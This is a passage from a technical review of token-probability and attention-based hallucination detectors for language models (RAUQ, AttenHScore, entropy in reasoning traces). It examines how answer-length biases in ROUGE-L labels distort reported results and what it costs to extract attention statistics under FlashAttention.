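The small weight on the attention term somewhat understates attention's influence, because the new signal is on a different scale. With a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, entropies of 0.41 and 1.38 give signals of 11.35 and 10.38, which differ by 0.87 after multiplication by 0.9. If the previous token's confidence is 11, moving the attention weight from 0.2 to 0.8 changes the result by 0.66. Attention can therefore affect the ranking, though its share of the total is small.

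### RAUQ's results and ablations

The main tests used four base models and 12 datasets, of which seven were for question answering, three for summarisation and two for translation. The models always took the most probable token. Quality labels came from accuracy on two datasets, from a learned translation metric on two, and from AlignScore on the rest. Vazhentsev and colleagues computed PRR over only the first half of the rejection curve, on the grounds that few users would discard more than half of the answers. The average PRRs were:

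| Model | Whole-answer probability | Perplexity | Semantic entropy | RAUQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.342 | 0.370 | 0.230 | 0.413 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.291 | 0.331 | 0.240 | 0.335 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.357 | 0.385 | 0.257 | 0.422 |
| Falcon-3 10B | 0.301 | 0.326 | 0.268 | 0.351 |

With every model, RAUQ had the highest average of the training-free methods, including those that sample several answers. Its lead over perplexity was consistent but modest, ranging from 0.004 to 0.043. In AUROC, averaged over models and types of task, the lead was only 0.006 (0.716 compared with 0.710).

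The first two columns of results also compare a sum with a mean, because the negative logarithm of the whole answer's probability is the sum of its token scores. The mean did better on average with all four models, but not on every dataset. With Llama-3.1 8B, the sum had a PRR of 0.459 on SciQ, a set of science questions, while the mean had 0.244. On SamSum, a set of dialogue summaries, the sum had 0.050 and the mean had 0.456.

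On TruthfulQA, RAUQ's PRR with Qwen-2.5 7B was −0.020, slightly worse than discarding answers at random. Vazhentsev and colleagues also read the 20 most suspect and 20 least suspect TruthfulQA answers from Llama-3.1 8B. Of the most suspect answers, 95% were wrong, but so were half of the least suspect, and most of these repeated common misconceptions. Carrying uncertainty forward from earlier tokens cannot help when the scores for those tokens show no uncertainty.

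The ablations changed one part of RAUQ at a time, again with Llama-3.1 8B:

| Version | Average PRR |
|---|---|
| Full method | 0.413 |
| Inherits the previous token's probability instead of its confidence | 0.399 |
| Takes the mean of the confidences, without logarithms | 0.393 |
| Inherits nothing, but keeps attention | 0.388 |
| Takes the median confidence | 0.346 |
| Inherits confidence without weighting it by attention | 0.330 |
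| Multiplies probability by attention | 0.322 |
| Adds the logarithms instead of averaging them | 0.198 |

The version without attention did worse than plain perplexity, so carrying uncertainty from one token to the next is not useful in itself. One likely reason is that with $\alpha$ at 0.2 and no attention weight, 80% of each token's confidence passes to the next token. The first token then dominates the score of a short answer, even if the later words have little to do with it. Simply multiplying probability by attention also did badly, but this doesn't directly test AttenHScore, which uses a different attention weight for a different purpose.

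Adding the logarithms gave the worst result. The earlier calculation suggests that this is because the sum mostly reflects the number of tokens in the answer. A token with a probability of 0.95 adds only 0.05 to a plain sum of negative log-probabilities, but in RAUQ its confidence may settle near 0.43, which adds 0.84. MMLU was the exception, with a PRR of 0.658 for the sum and 0.549 for the mean, but its answers were at most three tokens long, so their length could hardly vary.

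The choice of rule for combining layers made little difference. The maximum gave 0.413, the median 0.412 and the mean 0.404.

Attention adds less for instruction-tuned models. Across Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and the larger GPT-OSS 20B, RAUQ's average PRR was 0.379, compared with 0.365 for mean token entropy, which uses no attention weights.

The size of RAUQ's advantage is uncertain for two reasons. Vazhentsev and colleagues chose $\alpha = 0.2$ on a small separate set of answers from Llama-3.1 8B, which gave that model a slight advantage over the other three. They also report an average PRR of 0.388 in another table for what appears to be the same model and settings. Nearly all of the difference from 0.413 comes from CNN/DailyMail, a news-summary dataset on which RAUQ scored 0.452 in one table and 0.157 in the other. If perplexity's result stayed the same, the lower average would reduce RAUQ's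 lead with this model from 0.043 to 0.018.

AttenHScore was not among the baselines, so these results do not establish which of the two methods is better.

### How answer length affects the labels

Adding up token scores makes long answers look riskier, even when the model is confident in every token. Twenty tokens with a probability of 0.9 each have a total negative log-probability of 2.11. A one-token guess with a probability of 0.15 has 1.90, so it looks safer. AttenHScore's probability multiplier makes this worse by limiting how much a single token can contribute. With equal attention, four tokens at 0.9 score higher than any one-token answer, however uncertain.

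This is a fault only if long answers are no more likely to be wrong. In many studies, however, the labels also penalise length, as ROUGE-L did with the wordy answer about a dagger. If the reference is one word and the answer contains it among $n$ words, the ROUGE-L score is

$$\frac{2}{n+1}$$

Janiak and colleagues asked a model when *Pride and Prejudice* was written. It replied that Jane Austen wrote it and that it was published in 1813. The reference answer was "1813". The 12-word reply scored 0.15, below their threshold of 0.3, so a true answer counted as a hallucination. A correct one-word answer fails at that threshold once the model expands it to six words, or to four words at the threshold of 0.5 that Zhao and colleagues used.

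ROUGE-L also gives some wrong answers too much credit. For example, "23 episodes" scores 0.5 against a reference of "24 episodes" because one of the two words matches. But Janiak and colleagues report that the most frequent error was penalising correct answers for their length.

Janiak and colleagues measured the consequences with Llama-3.1 8B Instruct and Mistral 7B Instruct. The models answered between 3,610 and 4,150 questions from each of Natural Questions, TriviaQA and SQuAD, and were told to be as brief as possible. The prompt contained only the question in one condition and began with five example questions and short answers in the other. The researchers labelled every answer twice, once with ROUGE-L and once by asking GPT-4o-mini whether the answer agreed with the reference. They counted refusals to answer as hallucinations.

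The two sets of labels sometimes differed widely. Without examples, Mistral answered 7.8% of Natural Questions correctly according to ROUGE-L and 39.0% according to the judge. For Llama with five examples, the figures were 28.1% and 29.2%. Examples lead a model to answer in the reference's format, which removes much of the disagreement.

To see which labels were better, three annotators independently checked 200 of Mistral's answers to Natural Questions. Their agreement was good (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.799). They found that only 40% of the answers ROUGE-L marked as hallucinations were wrong, compared with 74% of those the judge marked. Each method caught 96% of the wrong answers.

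These figures exaggerate ROUGE-L's error rate in ordinary use because Janiak and colleagues selected answers on which it disagreed with the judge. The sample must also have included some answers on which the two agreed, since two methods that always disagreed could not both catch 96% of the errors. The check is good evidence that the judge is usually right when the two conflict, although about a quarter of the answers it flagged were correct.

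Wang and colleagues defend ROUGE-L for datasets with short answers, citing examples from their own experiments and comparing the method to marking an exam by looking for key words. For long answers, they recommend a more robust method. Their defence is reasonable when the model answers briefly, but Mistral's results show that a model asked for short answers may not give them.

### Length as a detector

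When labels penalise length, a detector can do well by measuring length. Janiak and colleagues tested this directly by using the length of the answer as a score. The table gives AUROCs averaged over the three datasets, without examples in the prompt:

| Score | Llama, ROUGE-L | Llama, judge | Mistral, ROUGE-L | Mistral, judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer length | 0.790 | 0.643 | 0.908 | 0.644 |
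| Perplexity | 0.715 | 0.725 | 0.737 | 0.570 |
| EigenScore | 0.763 | 0.686 | 0.817 | 0.656 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.751 | 0.760 | 0.782 | 0.712 |

With ROUGE-L labels, answer length detected hallucinations better than all three detectors did for both models. With the judge's labels, it lost most of that advantage. EigenScore's performance also fell for both models, and its scores correlated with answer length at 0.83 and 0.89. Semantic entropy's performance was more stable.

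Among the established detectors, perplexity with Mistral on Natural Questions had the largest fall in AUROC between ROUGE-L and the judge, from 0.852 to 0.584. Janiak and colleagues call this a 45.9% drop, but they divide the difference by the lower figure. As a share of the original AUROC, the drop is 31%. The AUROC for answer length itself fell slightly further on the same answers, from 0.934 to 0.634. The effect was far from universal, and perplexity with Llama did slightly better under the judge than under ROUGE-L.

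Length still predicts errors better than guessing, with an AUROC of about 0.64 under the judge's labels. With five examples in the prompt, its AUROC was 0.693 for Mistral, about the same as EigenScore (0.694) and higher than perplexity (0.635). For Llama, it was 0.671, well below perplexity (0.784). The claim that length rivals more complex detectors therefore holds only for some methods and models.

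Another experiment repeated the sentences in Mistral's answers. On Natural Questions, the AUROC under ROUGE-L rose from 0.852 to 0.935 after one repetition and to 0.964 after four. Repeating a sentence adds no evidence about whether it is true, so the higher AUROC must come from the effect of length on the labels, the scores or both.

None of the AUROCs in the study's tables is below 0.5, even for scores that barely work, so Janiak and colleagues may have reversed scores that ranked answers in the wrong direction. If so, perplexity's AUROC of 0.852 could mean that answers failing ROUGE-L had *lower* perplexity than those that passed. That would fit the correlation of −0.42 they found between perplexity and length for Mistral. It would also resemble what happened to perplexity in the tests of AttenHScore.

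Label errors can inflate a detector's score when they follow a pattern that the detector also follows. They don't always do so. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* (2026), which built a benchmark from questions about retrieved documents, found that noisy labels made detection worse.

### What length could explain about AttenHScore

Labels that penalise length could favour AttenHScore over perplexity. Suppose, for example, that the reference answer is "a dagger" and two models get it right. One answers "a dagger", with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.5. The other answers "In the portrait King Henry is seen holding a dagger", with the same probabilities for the last two words and 0.95 for each of the other eight.

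| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| ROUGE-L | 1.00 | 0.33 |
| Label at a threshold of 0.5 | right | wrong |
| Perplexity | 1.58 | 1.14 |
| AttenHScore without its attention factor | 0.53 | 0.91 |

Both answers are true, but ROUGE-L labels the longer one a hallucination. AttenHScore rates the longer answer as more likely to be a hallucination, which counts as a success, while perplexity rates it as less likely, which counts as a failure. If a dataset contains many such pairs, AttenHScore's AUROC will rise and perplexity's may fall below 0.5, even though neither score has detected a false statement.

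The published results largely fit this pattern. AttenHScore's largest gains came on CoQA and SQuAD, the two datasets that Zhao and colleagues describe as having longer answers. Only on these datasets did perplexity score below 0.5 under ROUGE-L, with all three models on SQuAD and with Vicuna 7B on CoQA.

The results also depend heavily on the labelling rule. With Vicuna on SQuAD, switching from ROUGE-L to sentence similarity labels, with the same answers and scores, raised perplexity's AUROC from 0.261 to 0.514 and lowered AttenHScore's from 0.809 to 0.719. This cut AttenHScore's lead from about 0.55 to about 0.2.

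AttenHScore still did best on CoQA and SQuAD under the similarity rule, but that rule may penalise length too. Wang and colleagues warn that a few extra words can make two equivalent answers look different when software compares them as vectors. With Llama-3 8B on SQuAD, raising the required similarity from 0.7 to 0.9 increased AttenHScore's AUROC from 0.821 to 0.872. Raising the ROUGE-L threshold also increased it. Stricter rules reject more answers that are correct but wordy, so length could explain both increases.

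In the tests of RAUQ on CoQA with Llama-3.1 8B, the sum of negative log-probabilities had a PRR of 0.262 and the mean had 0.259. Vazhentsev and colleagues limited these answers to 20 tokens and labelled them with AlignScore. Under those conditions, summing brought almost no benefit, although AttenHScore had beaten perplexity by a wide margin on the same dataset.

Length is a likely explanation for AttenHScore's results, but it has not been tested. Wrong answers may really have been longer, in which case a summed score would capture a useful signal. The windows also limit how far the score can grow. Janiak and colleagues asked the SQuAD questions without the passages, so their length figures do not transfer directly to tests in which the model could read the text. Perplexity could also fall below 0.5 for another reason, such as models confidently copying the wrong phrase from a passage.

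Answer length also affects RAUQ somewhat, although the method averages its token scores. The first token keeps its full probability as its confidence, while the confidence of later tokens falls towards a lower level. If every token has a probability of 0.95 and an attention weight of 0.7, a one-token answer scores 0.05 and a four-token answer 0.39. A very long one approaches 0.84. RAUQ can therefore rank a short answer as safer than a longer one even when the model gave every token the same probability.

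The main results for AttenHScore do not include length as a baseline. Adding it would only require counting the tokens in the existing answers. A stronger control would relabel the answers with human annotators or a reliable judge, then compare right and wrong answers of the same length. Among answers of equal length, length alone cannot do better than guessing, and the plain sum ranks answers identically to perplexity because it is a fixed multiple of perplexity's logarithm. If AttenHScore still beat perplexity in this comparison, the advantage would have to come from its probability multiplier, its attention factor or its windows.

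## Tests on multi-step reasoning and on models under four billion parameters

The main tests of AttenHScore used short factual answers from models with 7 to 13 billion parameters, so evidence about long chains of reasoning and smaller models has to come from related scores.

### School mathematics

One of the 12 datasets that Vazhentsev and colleagues used to test RAUQ was GSM8K, the set of school mathematics problems. Each model saw five examples, then wrote solutions of up to 256 tokens to 1,319 problems. A solution counted as right if its final answer was right. The table gives the PRRs:

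| Model | Whole-answer probability | Perplexity | RAUQ | Semantic entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | 0.310 | 0.303 | 0.323 | 0.366 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 0.268 | 0.456 | 0.458 | 0.380 |
| Gemma-2 9B | 0.310 | 0.256 | 0.283 | 0.328 |
| Falcon-3 10B | 0.364 | 0.307 | 0.344 | 0.381 |

All four scores did clearly better than random removal, so the signals carry over to short chains of reasoning. RAUQ beat perplexity with every model, by 0.002 to 0.037, but did worse than the plain probability of the whole answer with Gemma and Falcon. Semantic entropy, which compares several sampled answers, beat RAUQ with three of the four models, although it was well behind RAUQ on average across all 12 datasets. This is possibly because wording adds noise to token scores but does not affect whether two solutions reach the same answer.

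Attention contributed modestly to RAUQ's performance. With Llama, removing the attention weights lowered the PRR from 0.323 to 0.279. In a separate test, replacing each token's probability with the entropy-based signal raised the PRR from 0.310 to 0.365, though this version also gave attention a smaller weight.

Vazhentsev and colleagues also classified the errors in the TruthfulQA answers that RAUQ scored as most and least suspect. The 20 most suspect answers contained 7 reasoning errors and 12 factual ones, and the 20 least suspect contained 3 reasoning errors and 7 factual ones. These numbers are too small to show whether RAUQ detects one kind of error better than the other.

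### Uncertainty over a long solution

In *REWIND*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Qwen2.5-Math-7B attempt each of the 500 competition problems in MATH-500 twenty times. They tested how well the token entropies in a solution predicted whether it was wrong. Mean entropy had an AUROC of 0.746, compared with 0.724 for the largest jump in entropy between neighbouring tokens and 0.677 for the highest entropy of any single token.

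Averaging therefore worked better than taking the maximum, probably because even correct solutions of this length contain some very uncertain tokens. The peak averaged 3.15 in correct solutions and 3.79 in wrong ones, a much smaller relative difference than for the mean, which averaged 0.18 and 0.37. This could be a problem for AttenHScore, which keeps its highest window score. A 20,000-token solution would have 1,000 windows of 20 tokens, and one may well look suspect by chance.

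Entropy also separated right from wrong solutions to the same problem. The model solved 463 problems on some attempts but not on others, and in 88% of these the wrong solutions had higher mean entropy than the right ones. This is more encouraging than Zhou and colleagues' finding that certainty mostly identified easy questions.

However, random sampling may have caused many of these errors. In Ding and colleagues' main experiments, the same model solved 48% of the problems at a temperature of 1 and 67% at 0.25, where it picks unlikely tokens less often. They also found that wrong solutions had higher entropy on problems the model usually solved than on those it rarely or never solved. Entropy is therefore better at detecting occasional errors than errors the model makes every time, as it is for factual answers (see earlier sections).

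Changes in uncertainty during a solution may also help detect errors. *ERR+* (2026) found that, after an initial exploratory phase, the running mean of token entropy fell more sharply in correct solutions than in wrong ones. A detector could track this mean while the model is still writing. But a fixed threshold may not suit every stage. *Entropy trajectory shape predicts LLM reasoning reliability* (2026) reports that the expected calibration error of token probabilities rose from 0.186 at the first reasoning step to 0.312 at the eighth.

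That study had more success tracking the model's uncertainty about its final answer after each step. This uncertainty fell steadily in 73.7% of solutions, and accepting only those raised accuracy by 5.8 percentage points. Selecting by uncertainty at the last step alone raised accuracy by 2.2 points, and selecting by chain length raised it by 2.6.

### Confidence in windows

Reasoning models write a long chain of intermediate steps, often called a trace, before they answer. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Think with Confidence*, used token confidence to decide which traces to trust. They define the confidence at position $i$ from the $k$ most likely tokens:

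$$C_i = -\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln P_i(j)$$

$P_i(j)$ is the probability of the $j$-th most likely token. Despite the minus sign, a higher value means more confidence, because a peaked distribution gives the less likely tokens very small probabilities. With $k = 4$, probabilities of 0.90, 0.06, 0.03 and 0.01 give a confidence of 2.76, and probabilities of 0.30, 0.26, 0.24 and 0.20 give 1.40.

Fu and colleagues average over a sliding window, typically of 2,048 tokens, because an average over the whole trace can hide a local breakdown. They look at the windows with the lowest averages or at the end of the trace.

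The system can also use the lowest window confidence to stop a trace early. For each question, it first generates 16 complete traces and sets a threshold based on the lowest window confidence in each. It then abandons any later trace as soon as a window's confidence falls below the threshold. This works in real time, but only after the model has answered the same question 16 times.

When all the traces were available, Fu and colleagues took a vote among 512 of them. On problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics tournament, the vote was right 69.6% of the time with an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. Keeping only the 10% of traces with the most confident endings, and weighting their votes by confidence, raised accuracy to 83.9%. With GPT-OSS-120B on the same problems, the same filter lowered accuracy from 92.9% to 88.9%. The most confident traces can share a wrong answer, and discarding the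 others removes votes that might have outweighed it.

These experiments rank traces for the same question against each other. A cascade's task is harder because it must decide whether a single answer is good enough without other answers to compare it with. The window also needs adjusting for shorter solutions. *Efficient Test-Time Inference via Deterministic Exploration of Truncated Decoding Trees* (2026) cut it to 64 tokens to apply the method to GSM8K solutions from a model with half a billion parameters.

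Length could again explain why confidence predicts accuracy. *Think Deep, Not Just Long* (2026) grouped reasoning traces by various measures and correlated each measure with the groups' accuracy. The average correlation was between 0.22 and 0.61 for measures of confidence, and −0.59 for the number of tokens. Length therefore predicted group accuracy about as well as the best confidence measure, with shorter traces tending to be more accurate. Correlations between group averages also tend to look stronger than those between individual answers.

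### Attention to earlier steps

Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Detection and Mitigation of Hallucination in Large Reasoning Models*, examined two reasoning models, R1-7B and R1-14B (7 and 14 billion parameters), for signs that later steps build on earlier mistakes.

Sun and colleagues first gave each step a "reasoning score". At each token, they converted the vectors from several later layers into next-token distributions and measured how far these were from the model's final distribution. The step's score is the average difference. They interpret a low score as shallow pattern-matching and a very high one as overthinking.

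For each step in the last quarter of the trace, Sun and colleagues then find the five earlier steps that receive the most attention. The attention score is the share of those five with abnormal reasoning scores, meaning scores in the lowest quarter for the trace or above a fixed limit. It doesn't measure whether the steps are incorrect, although Sun and colleagues describe it as attention to earlier incorrect steps.

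The traces came from a dataset they built to contain persuasive errors. They labelled a trace as hallucinated if, from some step onwards, more than 90% of 16 fresh continuations failed. They used another model to remove obviously illogical traces, and had people check borderline cases within a time limit. For the detection test, they kept one true and one hallucinated trace per question. This is a useful design because a detector cannot succeed just by recognising hard questions. The AUROCs for R1-7B were:

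| Score | Mathematics | Science | Multi-hop questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace length | 0.535 | 0.551 | 0.582 |
| Perplexity | 0.703 | 0.543 | 0.643 |
| Full method | 0.798 | 0.653 | 0.736 |

Perplexity was still somewhat useful for mathematics and multi-hop questions, even though the errors were persuasive. Length was only slightly better than guessing. The full method is a weighted sum of the average reasoning score, its early fluctuation, the attention score, and the correlation between reasoning score and perplexity. With R1-14B on mathematics, it reached 0.729, compared with 0.653 for perplexity.

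The tuned weights suggest how much attention contributes. For R1-7B on multi-hop questions, Sun and colleagues report a best weight of 0.3 for the attention score and zero for everything else, so attention to abnormal steps apparently produced the 0.736 result by itself. For mathematics, attention had a weight of 0.8 in this test but zero in another test that ranked several traces for the same question. This instability is unsurprising because the search covered 14,641 combinations of weights and the mathematics set has only 57 questions. The attention score also depends on internal vectors, so it cannot be computed from attention weights and generation probabilities alone.

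### Finding the wrong step

A detector that flags a whole solution doesn't show where the mistake is. Ding and colleagues use entropy to choose where the model should start rewriting. Their method finds the token with the highest entropy, then looks up to five tokens back for the largest jump in entropy. If successive entropies are 0.1, 0.2, 1.5, 1.4 and 1.9, the peak is at the fifth token but the largest jump is at the third, so the method cuts there, or just after a nearby punctuation mark or other boundary. The model rewrites everything after the cut, and a rule based on token probabilities determines whether to keep the new version.

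On MATH-500, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-Math-7B from 72.6% to 77.6%, compared with a method that restarts at random points. On the 30 problems of AIME 2025, a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model improved from 16.7% to 26.7%, or from an average of five solved problems to eight. Each round added one guided restart to the ten random ones, so some of the gain could come from the extra attempt. Ablations suggest the choice of cutting point also helps.

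A restart anywhere before the error gives the model another chance to avoid it, so better answers do not prove that the method found the mistake. Ding and colleagues do not claim that the text before the cut is always correct. *MedEvo* (2026), which corrects medical reasoning, uses entropy more cautiously, to pick out a step and its immediate neighbours. A separate auditor then examines the question, images and reasoning to locate the error.

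High entropy may also mark a decision that could go either way. *FoE* (2026) reports that errors tend to follow entropy that is both high and highly variable, and its method intervenes at those points before the model writes the next token. Fu and colleagues likewise associate clusters of low-confidence words such as "wait" and "however" with later errors. But a model may also write "wait" before correcting itself, so a drop in confidence could come after a mistake and lead to its correction.

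### Attention in models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters

More and Pawar tested reasoning and small size together, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 3 billion parameters. Their main new measure starts from the average attention entropy in each layer, $E_l$. At each generated token, they calculate the standard deviation of this value across the model's $L$ layers:

$$s = \sqrt{\frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left(E_l-\bar{E}\right)^2}$$

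The measure $s$ is called "temporal attention dispersion", but it measures differences between layers at a single token, not changes over time. If three layers have entropies of 1, 2 and 3 at one token and 2, 3 and 4 at the next, attention has become more scattered in every layer, yet $s$ is 0.82 at both tokens.

More and Pawar averaged $s$ over each solution and combined it with the mean and maximum attention entropy and a measure of attention confidence. A second set of features came from the output probabilities. They describe the approach as needing no trained probe, but the reported results come from a logistic regression, a simple classifier, trained on solutions labelled right or wrong. The AUROCs were:

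| Test | Output features | Attention features | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, 1.5B | 0.690 | 0.699 | 0.009 |
| MATH-500, 1.5B | 0.626 | 0.675 | 0.049 |
| MATH-500, 3B | 0.582 | 0.658 | 0.076 |

More and Pawar suggest that attention becomes more informative in larger models and on harder problems, though they acknowledge that they did not vary model size and problem difficulty independently. But the AUROC of the attention features fell slightly from each row to the next, and the gain grew because the output features got worse faster. The best AUROC was only 0.699.

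The statistical evidence is also weaker than it looks. More and Pawar divided the solutions into five parts and tested on each part after training on the other four. They did this for ten different divisions. Their significance test treats the resulting 50 comparisons as independent, but the training sets overlap heavily and every solution appears in ten test sets. The reported p-values, as low as 0.00000006, therefore exaggerate the certainty. The test on the larger model used only 254 solutions. If half were wrong, an AUROC of 0.66 would have a standard error of about 0.03.

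Answer length could also affect these results. The maximum attention entropy is likely to rise in longer solutions, so if the models wrote more on problems they had trouble solving, the classifier could partly be measuring length. Binkowski and colleagues also tested SinkProbe, another trained classifier, on GSM8K. A later section compares trained classifiers with fixed formulas.

### From 360 million to 70 billion parameters

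Vazhentsev and colleagues ran RAUQ on much smaller models without changing its settings. The table compares PRRs for SmolLM-2 360M, Llama-3.2 1B and Llama-3.1 8B, using the four question-answering datasets and two translation datasets that all three models completed:

| Model | Perplexity, questions | RAUQ, questions | Perplexity, translation | RAUQ, translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 360M | 0.371 | 0.425 | 0.487 | 0.490 |
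| 1B | 0.310 | 0.356 | 0.427 | 0.495 |
| 8B | 0.347 | 0.414 | 0.380 | 0.452 |

In these tests, the signals showed no sign of disappearing in very small models. The 360-million-parameter model had the highest PRR for questions, and both smaller models scored higher than the 8-billion one on translation. On summaries, however, RAUQ did worse than the probability of the whole answer, with a PRR of 0.356 compared with 0.449 for the 360-million model, and 0.423 compared with 0.507 for the 1-billion model. With Llama-3.1 70B, RAUQ scored 0.360 on questions and 0.457 on translation, although the question average for that model includes three more datasets.

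Vazhentsev and colleagues left out GSM8K, MMLU and a set of medical questions for models with up to 1 billion parameters because the models got almost nothing right. If every answer is wrong, a detector has no good answers to keep. The results for these smallest models therefore cover factual questions, translation and summaries, but not reasoning.

The findings of Nakkiran and colleagues and of Mudgal on models of this size support different conclusions, which is a reason to check each model before relying on its probabilities.

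### Separating size from difficulty

*HalluScan* (Cherif, 2026) compared six hallucination detectors on four models with 1.5 to 3 billion parameters. None of the detectors uses token probabilities or attention weights, so the results do not test those signals directly, but they illustrate how hard it is to draw conclusions about small models. The best detector, which asked the model to rate its own answer, had an AUROC of 0.688 over all 600 answers. Semantic entropy tended to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones, and its AUROC was only 0.527 after Cherif reversed the scores.

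The models got 93% of answers wrong on TruthfulQA, 74% on Natural Questions and 2.5% on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. A detector that ignored the answers and scored each question only by its dataset, high for TruthfulQA, medium for Natural Questions and low for ARC-Challenge, would have an AUROC of about 0.91. That is far above all six real detectors, even though it could not tell right answers from wrong ones within any dataset.

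Cherif also reports an average AUROC of 0.582 for Qwen2.5-1.5B and 0.503 for Qwen2.5-3B. The output features in More and Pawar also did worse with the larger of these two models. A change in accuracy can produce such differences even when the signal stays the same, so these results don't establish that errors become harder to detect as models grow.

A score that only separates easy questions from hard ones, tested on equal numbers of each, has an AUROC of 0.90 if the model gets 90% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones right. If a weaker model gets 50% of the easy questions and 10% of the hard ones right, the AUROC falls to 0.74, although the score for every question is the same. If the weaker model instead gets 90% of the easy questions and none of the hard ones right, the AUROC rises to 0.95.

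A fairer test would give the same questions to models of several sizes from one family, then compare each model's right and wrong answers to the same question. Sun and colleagues' pairs of traces come close to this design, but their models have 7 and 14 billion parameters. Ding and colleagues' repeated solutions would also work if the experiment covered smaller models and included lower temperatures, so that fewer errors came from chance. If a model never solves a problem, there are no right answers from it to compare with the wrong ones, so the test would need easier problems.

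## What it costs to read the signals during generation

Zhao and colleagues build AttenHScore on a model's "existing available signals", so nobody has to train or run an extra model. Generation probabilities take almost no extra work to read. But most software for running language models never stores the attention weights, so a detector has to do extra work to recover them.

### Generation probabilities

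A model already computes a logit for every token in its vocabulary each time it generates a token, so a detector only has to compute a few extra sums. Qwen3-0.6B has 0.6 billion parameters and a vocabulary of about 150,000 tokens. Generating a token takes roughly two arithmetic operations per parameter, or 1.2 billion. Computing the token entropy takes a few operations per vocabulary entry, or less than a million, which adds under 0.1% to the computation.

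The data that the software returns can be a tighter limit. vLLM, a widely used open-source program for serving models, can return the log-probability of each generated token and of a short list of likely alternatives. That is enough to compute perplexity, the top-token probability and the margin, but entropy requires the whole distribution. In the earlier example of one token at 0.5 and fifty at 0.01, the entropy is 2.65, but summing over only the 20 most likely tokens gives 1.22. Someone who controls the server can avoid this error by computing the entropy there, before the software discards the rest of the distribution.

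Some commercial interfaces return a similar short list of probabilities, and others return none. This matters less in a cascade, because the detector needs probabilities only from the small model, which usually runs on the developer's own hardware.

### Why the attention weights disappear

A graphics processor has a small, fast memory next to its computing units and a much larger, slower one further away. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends* documentation, basic attention creates a bottleneck by writing the full table of weights to the slower memory. Faster implementations use fused attention kernels such as FlashAttention. These programs compare queries with keys, apply the softmax and average the value vectors in one operation, without storing the table.

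Softmax divides by a total over the whole row, so no weight is final until the kernel has compared the query with every key. FlashAttention works through the keys in blocks and corrects its running total as it goes. Suppose a query has scores of 2 and 0 in one block and 3 and 1 in the next. After the first block, the highest score is 2, and the total of the exponentials relative to it is $e^0 + e^{-2} = 1.135$. The next block raises the highest score to 3, so the kernel multiplies the old total by $e^{-1}$, which gives 0.418, and adds 1.135 for the new scores to reach a final total of 1.553.

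The kernel rescales its running sum of value vectors in the same way and divides by the total at the end. This produces the correct output but not the individual weights. After the first block, the first token seemed to have 88% of the weight. Its true share is 24%, but the kernel never calculates that figure because it has already discarded the exponential it would need.

vLLM (2026) describes modern serving engines, including its own, as specifically optimised never to form the full table. A detector therefore needs either a slower attention implementation that stores the weights or a modified kernel.

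### Memory for a 2,000-token text

Qwen3-0.6B has 28 layers with 16 attention heads each. With two bytes per weight, the full tables for a text of 2,000 tokens take up

$$28 \times 16 \times 2000^2 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 3.58 \text{ GB}$$

The model's parameters take about 1.2 GB at the same precision. Doubling the length of the text quadruples the memory for the tables, to 14.3 GB. Almost half of the entries are zeros, because tokens cannot attend to later ones, but the basic implementation stores them anyway.

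Generation itself needs far less. The model keeps the keys and values of earlier tokens, so at each step it computes only the newest row of every table. At the 2,000th token, those rows take

$$28 \times 16 \times 2000 \times 2 \text{ bytes} \approx 1.79 \text{ MB}$$

A detector can reduce each row of attention weights to a few numbers and discard the rest. Attention to the preceding token is one number per head, or less than a kilobyte per step for the whole model. AttenHScore needs one running maximum for each earlier token, about 4 kilobytes if the maximum covers all heads. Memory is no obstacle to a detector that works token by token, provided the software gives it access to the newest row.

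Storing full attention tables can take more memory than a graphics processor has. *Rethinking Evaluation for LLM Hallucination Detection* used its own benchmark, TRIVIA+, to test ReDeEP, a detector that stores these tables. ReDeEP combines attention to a supplied text with changes between the model's layers. Of the 645 test responses, 14% exceeded the memory of a 95 GB graphics processor with Llama-2 7B, and 22% did with Llama-2 13B. The researchers gave those responses an uninformative score of 0.5. The longest context in TRIVIA+ has about 94,000 characters. At four characters per token, its full attention tables in Llama-2 7B would take about 1.1 terabytes.

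### Four classes of attention statistic

Most detectors need only a summary of each table. Volodichev, Savichev and colleagues (2026), in *FlashAttention with Statistics*, worked out which summaries a modified kernel can compute without storing the weights. They sort them into four classes by the extra work required:

| Class | Extra work | Measures |
|---|---|---|
| Fused | A few more running totals | Attention entropy, lookback ratio, largest weight in a row, van Dijk's divergence |
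| Lookup | A fixed number of scores per row, computed again | Attention to self (LLM-Check), to the preceding token (RAUQ) and to the start marker |
| Rescore | Every score computed a second time | Sink scores (SinkProbe and INTRYGUE), Laplacian eigenvalues, largest weight from a later token (DRAGIN and AttenHScore) |
| Dense | The whole table stored | TOHA |

In the fused class, the kernel updates a statistic alongside its own total. If the first block in the example above is the prompt, the kernel keeps 0.418 as the prompt's running total and divides it by 1.553 at the end, so the prompt's share of attention is 0.27. Entropy works too, because a weight is $p_j = e^{s_j - Z}$, where $s_j$ is the score and $Z$ is the logarithm of the row's total of exponentials. Substituting this into the entropy formula gives

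$$H = -\sum_j p_j \ln p_j = Z - \sum_j p_j s_j$$

and the kernel can accumulate the last sum block by block. In the example, $Z$ is 3.44 and the sum is 2.49, so the entropy is 0.95.

FlashAttention already saves $Z$ for each row. A second small program then gets the attention weight on the preceding token by recomputing that one score, $s$, and evaluating $e^{s - Z}$.

A sink score is harder to compute because it uses the weights in a column, each of which belongs to a different row. Each row has its own total, which is final only at the end of that row, so the program has to compute every score again once the totals are known. TOHA's network of shortest links between tokens depends on the whole table at once, and Volodichev and colleagues have no shortcut for it.

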